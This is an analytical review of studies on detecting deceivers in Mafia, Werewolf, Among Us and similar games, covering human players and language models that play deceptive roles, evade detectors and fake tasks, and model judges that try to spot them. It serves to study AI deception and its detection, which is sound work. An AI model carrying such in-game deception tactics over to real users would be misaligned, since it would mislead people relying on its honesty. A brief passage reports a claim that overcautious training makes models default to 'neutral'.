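Failed missions in Avalon usually leave several possible evil pairs, and players then have to rely on the votes and on what people say. Their words help only if they contain cues that distinguish evil players from good ones, so it makes sense to check the text for such cues before asking how well anyone reads them.

Researchers test whether deceivers' words give them away by having a program sort players by role from the transcripts. If the program succeeds, the text differs between roles, but the difference may not come from lying. A failure doesn't rule out cues, since the program may have missed them.

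### Human players

On the forum Mafiascum, one day of a Mafia game usually lasts two weeks, and players write thousands of words. In *The Mafiascum Dataset*, de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) turned 685 of these games into 9,676 documents, each containing everything one player wrote in one game. They then trained a simple statistical classifier on word counts that earlier research had linked to lying and on a numerical summary of each player's vocabulary.

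The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.59, meaning that when given one random mafia player and one random honest player, it rated the mafia player as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its average precision (roughly, the share of real mafia among the players it flags) was 0.29, against 0.23 by chance. Longer documents helped up to a point. The AUROC was 0.65 for players who wrote at least 5,000 words, but 0.62 for those who wrote more than 11,000. The paper's abstract gives 0.68 instead of 0.65, but in the paper's results, 0.68 is the figure for players who wrote 5,000 to 6,999 words.

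Few of the familiar signs of lying appeared as expected. De Ruiter and Kachergis tested 18 cues from a 2015 meta-analysis of deception research, and six differed significantly between the roles. Mafia players wrote shorter sentences and used more third-person pronouns, as expected, but the other four differences were the opposite of those predicted. For instance, liars are supposed to avoid the word "but", yet the mafia used it more. Mafia players also posted less often but at greater length, perhaps because they waited to hear a genuine opinion first.

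Even a real cue may hold for only one group of players. One forum member had found that newcomers who greet everyone at the start of a game are more likely to be mafia. De Ruiter and Kachergis looked for this pattern among their mostly experienced players and did not find it.

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, studied much shorter games, in which each daytime chat lasted two and a half minutes. They recruited 460 people online and kept 44 games, nearly all with two mafiosi. They built classifiers on the early language models BERT and GPT-2 and gave them only the chat, not the votes. They trained the classifiers on 39 games and tested them on the other five.

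The two best versions were right about 74% of the players who had spoken, compared with 62% for random guessing. But a program that always answered "bystander" would also score 74%, because 29 of those 39 players were bystanders. The two versions did better than chance at picking out suspects. Five of the ten players each version ranked as most suspicious were mafia, where chance would give two or three. There is some signal here, but the evidence comes from only ten mafiosi in five games.

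In 2024, Yoo and Kim, in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, gave GPT-4 transcripts from 15 of the same games, cut off after different days, and asked it to name both mafiosi. It named at least one in 81% of the transcripts and both in 19%. Their random baseline named at least one 33% of the time, but it drew from twelve names when the average game had fewer than ten players, so chance was closer to 40%, still far below GPT-4's result. The older GPT-3.5-turbo named at least one in 42% of the transcripts, which is about chance.

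When Yoo and Kim gave GPT-4 game transcripts and asked it to name one living suspect, it was right 45% of the time, while the bystanders' own votes were right roughly 30% of the time. The transcripts included votes and night kills as well as conversation, so GPT-4's score doesn't measure how much words alone reveal. On the shortest transcripts, GPT-4 and the players were both right 33% of the time. GPT-4's lead came entirely from later days, when there were more votes and deaths to reason from.

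### Is a model's mafioso harder to spot?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared Mafia games played by language models with games played by people. Copies of GPT-4o played 35 ten-player games, with two mafiosi in each, and could choose when to speak, as people do in a chat room. A detector built on GPT-4-Turbo then named two suspects in each transcript from these games and from 28 of the human games collected by Ibraheem and colleagues, without access to the players' roles.

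| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafioso named | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Chance level | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both mafiosi named | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Chance level | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The detector did better on the human games, but this is too little evidence for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people. In the first row, the detector was right on 58 of 111 model transcripts and 51 of 87 human ones. That difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points even if each transcript were a separate game, and they are not, because the researchers cut each game at several days and counted every piece. On day 4 the detector did better on the model games, with 78% against 62.5%, though only 17 transcripts are that long.

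The GPT-4o games were also much longer, averaging nearly 30,000 words against about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues doubt that this length overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it saw more days. But each additional day also brings more votes and deaths, which the detector used in its explanations, so it might have gained from the votes even if it handled the extra text badly.

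Even if the gap is real, it need not come from skillful lying, because the detector has to tell the mafia from the bystanders in the same game. In one game it accused a bystander called Ronny, who had been defensive and had tried to turn suspicion on others. Kao and colleagues treat this as a success for the mafia agents, but it could equally be a failure by Ronny to sound innocent. If GPT-4o sounds suspicious even as a bystander, its mafia agents can escape detection without lying well. The experiment does show that GPT-4o's mafia agents were not conspicuously easy for a detector of about the same generation to identify.

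### Twelve models playing Werewolf in Chinese

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang et al., November 2026) looks much more closely at what models write, analyzing 5,404 public statements from 150 games on a Chinese platform. Twelve models played, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each game had twelve seats: three ordinary wolves, a wolf king who can shoot someone when he dies, four ordinary villagers, and a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard on the good side.

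The main analysis compares 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. It leaves out every special role because including them would make the comparison misleading: a seer, unlike a villager, has inspections to report. It also adjusts for statement length and for which model wrote the statement.

The researchers counted words using a dictionary of twelve categories. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers. They also talked more about themselves and other players, and used fewer aggressive words. "Emotional intensification" separated the roles best, but a random wolf statement would outscore a random villager statement in that category only about 57% of the time (counting ties as half), which is close to the classifier's performance on Mafiascum.

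The dictionary counts the Chinese word *tai* ("too") as emotional, but the players weren't using it to express emotion. In one game, two players both reported having checked player 5 and found them good, and a wolf weighing the two claims called this "too much of a coincidence" (*tai qiao*). The dictionary also counted a villager's remark that a vote was "too absurd" as emotional. When Cui and colleagues deleted *tai* from the list of thirteen words, the difference between wolves and villagers fell from 0.139 hits per hundred words to 0.002. Wolves in these games did write *tai* more often, but a word count doesn't explain why.

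Three human raters then scored 392 of the statements without knowing who had written them. They scored wolves higher on emotional emphasis, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves, and, most of all, explaining their innocence at excessive length (0.42 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3). The raters' scores for emotion barely correlated with the dictionary's. The raters found no clear difference in unfounded confidence, although wolves had used more of the dictionary's certainty words.

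### What five judges could tell from one statement

Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to guess from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. The 480 test statements were split evenly between the two sides, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main test, each judging model was told which model had made the statement and was shown four other statements by that model, two as a wolf and two as a villager, all from other games.

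| Judge | With no examples | With two examples of each role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.9% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.8% | 70.2% |

All five judges beat chance with the examples, but without them they were often not far above it. The comparison between columns is rough because the researchers confirm identical test statements only for the second. Answers that failed to name a side count as wrong, which lowers GLM's score in particular. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so stronger models might detect more.

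The examples probably help because they show how this particular speaker sounds in each role. In a side experiment that supports this reading, simple classifiers trained to recognize one model's wolves were right only 52.7% of the time on statements by the other eleven models. So each model seems to have its own habits when it plays a wolf. Those habits could help a player who has faced the same model many times much more than one meeting it for the first time.

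### The role or the lie?

Even if wolves and villagers reliably use different words, the difference may come from their roles rather than from deceit. A wolf has to steer votes away from its partners, and it may spend more of the game answering accusations. A program that learns to recognize players defending themselves will flag some wolves, but also any villager who is accused.

Cui and colleagues tested how distinctive a player's role alone can make their words. They trained a standard text classifier to separate wolves, including wolf kings, from ordinary villagers, and it was right 88.1% of the time. Then they trained the same kind of classifier to separate the seer, witch, hunter and guard from ordinary villagers. All of these players are on the good side, so there was no deceiving faction to detect, but the classifier was still right 89.8% of the time.

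Both scores are higher than we should expect in a new game, because statements from one game could appear in both the training and the test data. Even so, a program can score almost 90% at telling roles apart when no deceit is involved, so a high score on wolves is no evidence that it has learned to recognize lying.

The same problem arises in human games. In one test game, Ibraheem and colleagues' GPT-2 classifier gave its highest rating, a 98% chance of being mafia, to a bystander. By the researchers' hand count, mafiosi in five training games referred to other players about twice as often as bystanders did. But this bystander was accusing people, as a good villager should. De Ruiter and Kachergis point out an even simpler shortcut on some Mafia sites. If nobody disputes a player's claim to a special role, that player is almost certainly honest, so a program can clear people just by spotting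 such claims. The problem is smaller on Mafiascum, where players usually don't know which roles are in the game.

Cui and colleagues ran an experiment to get closer to a cause. For each of 200 moments when a villager had been about to speak, they showed six models up to eight of the preceding statements. Each model wrote the next statement three times, under different instructions: that it was a villager and should speak normally, that it was secretly a wolf but wished to speak as a villager, and that it was a wolf and had to avoid suspicion. The conversation and the seat stayed the same, so any consistent difference came from the instructions.

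When playing a wolf speaking like a villager, the models used more words of certainty (0.16 more hits per hundred words) and more "emotional" words (0.10 more). The second effect again disappeared when *tai* was excluded. So a model that has just been told it is a wolf writes a little differently even before it has any voting history to explain away. The instructions also named no teammates, so knowledge of the other wolves can't have caused the shift.

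The experiment leaves most other explanations open. The wolf instructions changed the model's identity and goal together, and also asked it to act a part by telling it to "speak as an ordinary villager". A model might sound more certain because it is hiding something, or because it is imitating its idea of a villager. The results also don't fully match the games: wolves used more words of logical reasoning than villagers in the games, but models with the wolf instructions used fewer. Nobody checked whether any statements in the games or the experiment were false. For these reasons, Cui and colleagues say they have found language associated with a role, not a mechanism specific to deception. A cleaner test would have a wolf and a villager answer the same accusation, with the same instruction to clear their name.

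### Vague answers

Ibraheem and colleagues distinguish between falsehoods, lies, and deception. A falsehood is a statement that isn't true, a lie is a statement the speaker doesn't believe, and deception is getting someone to hold a false belief, which a careful player can do with true statements alone. Kao and colleagues ignore these distinctions when they define everything a mafioso says as a lie.

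In Among Us, models seem to mislead others mostly without outright lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games in which every player was Meta's Llama 3.2. Google's Gemini sorted the dialogue into types of deception. Of the statements it labeled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and 2.2% were outright falsehoods.

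Vagueness is typical of impostors but isn't enough to identify one, because equivocation was the dominant type for crewmates too. An honest crewmate who was near Storage and saw nothing would say the same sentence. Vagueness also didn't reliably help impostors win.

The same games do contain a cue that seems to help identify impostors. Impostors stated or denied facts, as opposed to proposing what the group should do, in 1.7% of their statements, and crewmates in 0.5%. Hearing one such statement should therefore more than triple the odds that the speaker is an impostor, but these statements are so rare that most meetings would pass without one. The labels are also unreliable. Gemini sorted all the statements by type of speech act three times, and gave only 41% of them the same label each time. The result also comes from one fairly small family of models, and other models may talk differently.

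### False alibis from honest players

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether players' statements are true rather than how they sound. Its game is much like Among Us, with five crew members and one impostor, and the models see pictures of the map and of the room they are in. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 played 270 games. A language model extracted individual claims, such as "I saw Diana in Security", from each player's speech, and a program compared them with the log of where everyone had been.

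The honest players were unreliable witnesses, and 15.1% of their checkable claims about where they had been and whom they had seen were false. Of all accusations, 11.5% had no support, meaning that the accuser had seen nothing relevant and nobody had named the suspect earlier in the meeting. The paper's abstract attributes both figures to the strongest agent, but they are averages over all three models. GPT-5.5, which won most often as the crew, got 16.4% of its checkable claims wrong, and Claude had the lowest error rate, 11.5%.

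Some of the honest errors look just like lies to the other players. In one game, an honest GPT-5.5 player said it had watched Diana walk out of Security after she had died. In another, a GPT-5.5 impostor claimed to have passed Eve alive in Security, but Eve was dead too.

Across all types of checkable claim, 23.2% of crew members' claims and 37.4% of impostors' claims failed the check. An impostor's claim is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to fail as a crew member's. A crew member who initially suspects five players equally, at 20% each, should raise that to 29% for a player who makes one failed claim. If five crew members and one impostor each made the same number of checkable claims, about three quarters of the failed claims would come from crew members.

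The value of a contradiction as evidence depends mostly on how often honest players get things wrong. The next table holds the impostor's rate at 37.4% and varies only the crew's.

| Share of honest claims that fail the check | Likelihood ratio of a failed claim | Chance that the speaker is the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 23.2% (measured) | 1.6 | 29% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 65% |
| 1% | 37 | 90% |

If crewmates rarely misremembered, a single false alibi would nearly prove that a player was an impostor. Better memory in the honest players would therefore expose liars even if nobody became better at judging them. Liars could adapt by saying less that anyone can check, but the impostors in these games hardly tried. Only about 1% of their false claims were close to the truth, such as saying "the whole time" about a room they had briefly visited. The rest contradicted the log outright.

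A player can't consult the log and will miss most of the contradictions. Yuan and colleagues report that the crew voted out the impostor after 75% of the meetings in which the impostor had told a checkable falsehood. But a crew member may also have seen the impostor next to the body, so this doesn't show that the falsehood led to the vote.

The measured rates of false claims depend on the program that extracts the claims. A human check of 200 extracted claims found only one mistake. But when the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the extractor on the same 30 games, the crew's rate of false location claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, and the impostors' rate rose from 20.5% to 30.0%. The likelihood ratio of 1.6 is therefore a rough figure, although honest players made plenty of false claims with either extractor.

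## Can models use faces, voices and movements?

In most experiments, language models work with text alone, either typing messages to each other or reading a transcript of what people said. They therefore miss much of what people at a table cite when they explain a suspicion, such as a late answer, a strained voice or a glance at another player. A transcript would leave out Oskar's stumbling and Lena's calm unless somebody had noted them. A model that misses a liar in a text game may be bad at reading cues, or it may never have received them.

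A few researchers have given models video and sound, or put models in a simulated world where they can watch each other move. The results are hard to interpret without knowing whether liars in these games look or sound different from honest players.

### Visible cues in human games

For *Automatic Long-Term Deception Detection in Group Interaction Videos* (2019), Bai, Bolonkin and colleagues filmed 44 games of The Resistance with 285 players, 113 of them spies. They trained a program to identify the spies using facial expressions, eye and head movements and sound, without a transcript. It reached an AUROC of 0.705, where 0.5 is chance. That is higher than the 0.59 from word counts on Mafiascum, though the games are very different. The 0.705 is probably a little too high, because the researchers searched for the features and weights that worked best on these games.

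The program needed long recordings. When Bai and colleagues had it make a prediction from the player's face in each ten-second clip and then averaged the predictions, it scored no higher than 0.55.

Kumar, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection in Group Video Conversations using Dynamic Interaction Networks*, found a more specific cue in 26 Resistance games by tracking who looked at whom, second by second. Spies looked at their fellow spies less than at other players. The honest players looked at both groups about equally. A detector built around these missing glances, along with how much each player spoke and drew attention, reached 0.753 from one-minute clips. Facial emotions alone reached 0.538. (The researchers had chosen the detector's features after analyzing all 26 games, including those they later tested it on, so this figure may be too high as well.)

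Avoiding a partner's eyes comes from knowing who the partner is, so it is a sign of a player's role and not necessarily of lying. It also may not expose the best liars, because spies shifted their gaze and drew other players' attention about as much as honest players did in the games the spies won.

### Judging statements on video

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* whether general-purpose models can tell true statements from false ones in recorded games. An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, accepts images or sound as well as text. In the recordings, people play One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night and one vote. The researchers used 819 statements from games between novices and 543 from YouTube games between more experienced players.

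To label the statements, the researchers first recorded what each player had done during the night, such as whose card the Robber had targeted. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the transcript, all the roles and the night actions, and it compared each statement with what the speaker knew at that moment. For example, a werewolf's claim to be the Seer is labeled "false", a villager's claim to be a villager is "true", and "I think Paul is suspicious" is "neutral". These labels mark lies rather than roles, which avoids the main problem with the text classifiers.

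The tested models had to give the same labels without knowing the roles. They received the rules, the conversation so far and the statement. In some conditions, they also received a picture.

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) expanded the test in a second paper, also called *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* but with a different subtitle. They tested twelve models instead of six, used 1,541 YouTube statements instead of 543, and added voice, a memory aid and two baselines. In the first paper, people checked 5% of the novice and YouTube labels and agreed with 87.8% of those. In the second, people checked 20% of the novice labels and left 96.6% of those unchanged. For models tested in both papers, the novice results are identical, so the second paper doesn't replicate them.

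The next table gives some of the novice results. "Checkable" statements are those whose correct label is "true" or "false". F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives its average over the three labels.

| Method | All statements correct | Checkable statements correct | F1 for false statements | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 84.5% | 0% | 0 | 30.5 |
| Random label | 33.5% | 33.1% | not given | 23.7 |
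| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% | 29.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.3% | 39.4% | 9.1 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% | 19.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.7% | 10.2% | 4.1 | 36.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 4.7% | 5.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.2% | 68.5% | 0 | 34.2 |

All twelve models labeled fewer statements correctly than a program that always answers "neutral". Part of that gap may come from unusable answers. GPT-4o mini's F1 of 88.3 on neutral statements is too high for its overall accuracy if both scores cover the same 819 statements, so one score may include unusable answers that the other leaves out.

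The score on checkable statements can also be misleading, because most of them are true. Llama 3 got 68.5% of them right without identifying a single lie. On the novice games, GPT-4o mini was much worse than GPT-4o at spotting false statements, although the first paper singles it out as especially good at separating truth from deception.

Kang and colleagues blame part of the failure on overcautious training, which they think makes models default to "neutral". They may be right, but the answer format also encourages this. A model that recognizes a factual claim but can't tell whether it is true has no label for that uncertainty, and since most statements are neutral, "neutral" is the sensible guess.

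### What the pictures added

The table provides little evidence about vision because GPT-4o mini's scores there are identical to its text-only scores and Llama 3 can't take images. The evidence about pictures comes from separate tests, mostly on GPT-4o mini. The first paper compared four conditions.

| What GPT-4o mini received | Novices: checkable correct | Novices: average F1 | YouTube: checkable correct | YouTube: average F1 |
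|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 39.4% | 44.5 | 37.4% | 50.5 |
| Text and one video frame | 38.6% | 47.0 | 29.3% | 47.9 |
| The same, describing the face first | 32.3% | 47.1 | 27.9% | 49.7 |
| The same, describing the body first | 37.8% | 47.2 | 31.3% | 50.0 |

With a frame added, the model got one fewer of the 127 checkable statements right on the novice games, and about 12 fewer of roughly 150 on the YouTube games. Average F1 rose by 2.5 points on the novice games and fell by 2.6 on the YouTube games. The first paper calls vision a "double-edged sword", while the second cites the rise on the novice games as confirmation that judging deception requires visual cues. A gain on one dataset and a similar loss on the other don't support that claim.

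The model did worse with more input. With three frames instead of one, it got 35.4% of the novices' checkable statements right. When Kang and colleagues gave it face, body and voice together, it got only 15.0% right, and its average F1 fell to 31.4, barely above the score for always answering "neutral". Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, also did worse on checkable statements when asked to describe the face, body or voice first.

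Text mattered far more than facial cues. GPT-4o mini's score on checkable statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4% without the earlier conversation. Adding a written memory of what each player had claimed and done raised the score slightly, from 39.4% to 41.7%. A contradiction of an earlier claim seems to be a better clue to a lie than anything the model got from the speaker's face.

### Predicting who looks suspicious

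Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, built an agent that uses facial expression and tone of voice to play One Night Ultimate Werewolf. When it plays with people, two programs sort each speaker's face and voice into eight categories, such as happy, angry or afraid. A small neural network combines these labels with who has accused or supported whom, and predicts how much each player suspects every other player. The agent then searches for the statement that should draw the least suspicion to itself, and Gemini 2.0 Flash puts that statement into words.

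The researchers retrained the network without the face labels and then without the tone labels. Its predictions got worse each time, both on games between agents and on recordings of human games. Without the emotional cues, the agent also won slightly less often against other agents, but it still won more than 60% of the time against each of them.

This is the clearest case of a system gaining from such cues, but the network learned to predict whom players suspect rather than who the werewolf is. If people distrust a nervous face, a program given images of that face can predict their distrust even when nervousness has nothing to do with guilt. The drop in wins is even weaker evidence, because the agents in those games had no faces or voices and instead chose a label like "happy" to attach to each message.

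Zhang and colleagues also had eight volunteers play ten games each, with four agents and no other humans. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, the best rival agent 40.6% and the humans 40.0%. The researchers didn't test a version without faces and voices against people, so we don't know whether these inputs helped. A newer Werewolf agent, *CaM-Wolf* (2026), talks with people through video and an animated avatar. Participants preferred this to typing, but their preference doesn't show whether it improved detection.

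### Deceiving by moving

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned Among Us into a three-dimensional game inside Minecraft. Six crewmates and two impostors see the world in first-person images and type messages in meetings. The characters have no changing facial expressions or audible voices, so the only non-verbal cues are their positions and actions.

The researchers listed 23 kinds of deception, 11 of them non-verbal. An impostor might pretend to do a task, follow a victim, check for witnesses before killing, run away afterwards or walk past a body without reporting it. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, labeled the game logs using this list. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.71, compared with 0.79 between two humans.

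The judge can also read the impostor's private note explaining its action, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in". Crewmates never see this note, and a well-faked task looks real to them. The study therefore counts how often impostors use movement to deceive, but not how often their movements give them away.

In 192 games with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing after checking for witnesses (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Both behaviors require a kill, and impostors win by killing, so some correlation was inevitable. In a further 1,152 games comparing twelve models, Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest impostor and won 70.8% of its games. The three best impostors faked tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst, but Kimi K2.5, the second best, relied more on false statements in meetings. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge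 that some of what they label deception may just be competent play.

The crewmates hardly ever found both impostors. They won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. In a smaller test, Qwen3.5-9B played the crew against each of three impostor models. When its crew voted someone out, that player was an impostor 64% of the time against the weakest model and 25% against the strongest, the same rate as removing a player at random at the start.

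Training on about 2,200 examples of correct votes raised the figure from 25% to 42%, although each percentage comes from only 16 games. The researchers had frozen the part of the model that processes images, so the gain came from better use of the visual information and text it already had.

The agents did need images for simpler tasks. When GPT-4.1 mini played the impostor without images, its kills fell from 3.0 to 0.2 per game, over five games in each condition, because it could no longer check for targets and witnesses. Agents in the main experiments also received every player's position as text, since impostors that had to find players from images alone made no kills in ten games.

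### Missing the cue, or no cue to miss?

A model can fail with video because it doesn't perceive the cue, or because the cue doesn't distinguish liars from honest players. Kang and colleagues favor something close to the first explanation. They say GPT-4o mini described faces and postures accurately but couldn't work out what they meant. However, they report no score for the descriptions, and even an accurate description won't help if liars and honest players make the same face.

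Perception sometimes fails. In one Minecraft game, Qwen3.5-9B delayed a kill because of two witnesses who weren't in the game. In another, it correctly saw someone standing next to its victim but showed poor judgment by continuing to choose victims who had others nearby.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test the same clips in several ways. They could train a detector on the pictures and sound alone to find out whether the cue carries information. They could also give the model human observers' description of the cue, so that it doesn't have to perceive the cue itself.

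| Detector trained on the clips | Model given human descriptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | No better than with text alone | The cue doesn't distinguish liars |
| Above chance | Better than with text alone | The model failed to perceive the cue |
| Above chance | No better than with text alone | The model can't interpret the cue |

A useful control would be to show the model a frame from the wrong moment. If that lowers the score as much as the right frame does, the picture is only distracting the model. A similar distraction probably lowered GPT-4o mini's score when it received face, body and voice cues together, since uninformative cues should not change a careful judge's score.

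Kang and colleagues came closest to running the first test when they tried two older multimodal lie-detection methods on the novice games. Both methods almost never identified a false statement, but they also answered "neutral" most of the time, so the result is weak evidence that there was little to see. The Resistance studies suggest the same thing. Bai and colleagues' program got almost no useful information from faces in short clips. The better cue was who avoids looking at whom, which develops over time and involves several people. A single frame can't show this, and a picture cropped to the speaker's face leaves out the person the speaker is avoiding. For single frames, missing information seems at least as likely an explanation as poor perception.

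A current model may see much better than the ones Kang and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Better vision would help only if the input contained useful visual cues. *Beyond Survival* (2025) offers longer material, a multimodal collection of televised Werewolf games. Kumar and colleagues have also published their second-by-second record of who looked at whom, which anyone could convert to text and give to a current model. If the model could identify the spies from that record but not from the video, the problem would be in how it perceives video.

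## What happens when looking suspicious no longer marks an enemy?

In an ordinary game of Werewolf, a villager who votes for whoever looks guiltiest votes roughly as a careful reasoner would. A village of language models can therefore win without any of them thinking about what the other players want. To tell strategic inference from cue reading, an experimenter needs a player who looks guilty but whom nobody should vote out. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, June 2026) adds such a player and is the most direct attempt so far to separate the two skills.

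### Cue sufficiency and the Jester

An ordinary game can have *cue sufficiency* for both sides, meaning that suspicion and incentives point to the same choice. A werewolf can follow almost the same rule as a villager by voting for the most suspicious player other than its partner. This vote helps remove a villager and lets the werewolf blend in.

The Jester wants the others' votes and so tries to pass for a clumsy werewolf. In Mittal's version, everyone else loses if the village votes out the Jester. If Mina's game had a Jester, Oskar's stumbling might mean that he was a werewolf, or that he wanted her to think so. For a villager, the value of voting out player $i$ is now

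$$g\,P(i\text{ is a werewolf})-c\,P(i\text{ is innocent})-L\,P(i\text{ is the Jester})$$

where $g$ is the gain from removing a werewolf, $c$ is the cost of losing an innocent player, and $L$ is the cost of losing the whole game on the spot. Without a Jester the last term is zero, and the best target is always the player most likely to be a werewolf. With a Jester, the guiltiest-looking player can be the worst target. A werewolf has an even simpler choice, since voting out a villager helps it and voting out the Jester is fatal.

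### How the game works

Mittal's game has ten players: six villagers, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, two werewolves and a Jester. There is no Seer. The same model plays every role. During the day, players bid for the right to speak, then vote, explain their votes and vote again. The second vote lets players change their choice after seeing how the first vote went.

After each statement, every other living player judges whether it was deceptive and gives a suspicion level $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The program, which builds on the game engine that Agarwal, Rana and colleagues made for *WOLF* (2025), combines these judgments into a running score:

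$$S_t=0.7\,s_t+0.3\,S_{t-1}$$

If a villager's score for Oskar is 0.2 and she rates his next statement 0.9, the new score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. After Oskar has spoken twice more, the 0.9 has a weight of only about 6%. The score measures how deceptive a player sounds, not the probability that the player is a werewolf, so a Jester who plays well should score high despite not being one.

Jesters and werewolves both had average suspicion scores between 0.65 and 0.81 for every model, while villagers and Doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.51. Suspicion therefore distinguished the liars from the honest players, but not Jesters from werewolves.

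### Who won

Mittal ran 60 games on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. In half of them, the Jester also received lessons that the same model had written after earlier games.

| Model | Lessons for the Jester | Villager wins | Werewolf wins | Jester wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | yes | 3 | 0 | 7 |
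| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Overall, the Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The paper's abstract reports that the Jester wins 60–70% of games, but only four of the six rows fall in that range. Without lessons, the DeepSeek and Llama Jesters won three and four games out of ten, fewer than the villagers. Each row is also very uncertain, since seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

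Mittal also ran a control without a Jester, on a single model. The villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of games with a Jester. With so few games, the true win rate without a Jester could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Villages don't usually do this well. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) found that villagers won 1.2% of games in a simulation without strategic communication. Agarwal and colleagues had models play 100 games on the original engine, with a Seer to help the village, and the villagers won 10. The difference may lie in how obvious the liars were. In Agarwal's games, an average of 60% of observers flagged a werewolf's statement as deceptive, and 50% flagged a villager's. In Mittal's, the figures were 82–94% for werewolves and 8–28% for villagers, depending on the model and on whether the Jester had lessons. Cue sufficiency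 requires a diagnostic cue, and Mittal's werewolves supplied an unusually good one. A Jester will badly hurt a village that can win every game by voting for whoever sounds like a liar, but will do less harm to one that barely notices liars.

### How well could a village do on suspicion alone?

Suppose the two werewolves and the Jester look equally guilty and everyone else looks innocent. Every day, the village votes out one of the guilty-looking players at random. If we ignore the night kills, the village hits a werewolf on the first day with probability 2/3. That leaves one werewolf and the Jester, so it hits the second werewolf with probability 1/2:

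$$P(\text{villagers win})=\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{3}$$

With a Jester in the game, villagers who read the cue perfectly and never vote out an innocent player would win a third of games, and the Jester would win the rest. Without a Jester, these villagers would win every game. This calculation is not Mittal's, but its predictions of 33% and 100% are very close to the observed 35% and 11 out of 11.

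The Jester's win rate can't directly measure failed theory of mind, because a lack of evidence can produce the same rate. Mittal uses it as a probe of theory of mind, reasoning that a player who worked out the Jester's goal would avoid voting the Jester out. But the villagers in the calculation could understand that goal completely and still lose two games in three, because they would know that one of three suspects wants to be voted out but wouldn't know which.

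Good reasoners might beat one third by using evidence other than suspicious behavior. For instance, they could watch who is reluctant to vote against an obvious suspect, since the werewolves lose if that suspect is voted out and is the Jester. This works only if the werewolves consider their own payoffs when they vote.

The close match is also partly luck. About half of the villagers' wins came after the werewolves had killed the Jester at night, a possibility the calculation ignores. A fairer comparison leaves out those games and the five that the werewolves won. In the remaining games, the DeepSeek and Llama villages won 11 of 30, or 37%, which is still close to the prediction. GPT-4.1's villages won none of 13. Choosing at random among three equally suspicious players would produce a result that bad about once in 200 tries.

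The calculation describes DeepSeek and Llama well but fails for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's Jester spoke in 13 of its 20 games, and the village voted the Jester out on the first day in all 13. Something in those games distinguished the Jester from the werewolves, who must have looked less guilty or at least attracted fewer votes. The villagers had been told that a player who acts overly suspicious might be the Jester, and a villager who took that seriously would have hesitated to vote for the most obvious suspect. GPT-4.1's villagers seem to have had usable evidence and voted contrary to it. For the other two models, the results don't show whether the villagers lacked evidence or failed to reason from it.

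### The outside judge

Mittal tested whether players could have recognized the Jester. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guessed the hidden roles from each surviving player's perspective. It identified villagers 83.5% of the time but the Jester only 25.1%. Since there are four roles, Mittal takes 25% as chance and concludes that the transcripts contain nothing that distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf.

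If that is right, the villagers' losses don't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the villagers had no evidence to reason from. But 25% is the wrong benchmark. It would be chance for a judge that picked evenly among the four roles, and this judge called most villagers villagers. The relevant comparison is how often it called a *werewolf* a Jester. A rate of 25% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart, while a rate of 5% would make the label "Jester" quite informative. A single judge's failure is also weak evidence that there was nothing to find, especially since GPT-4.1's villages picked out the Jester so consistently, though for the wrong reason.

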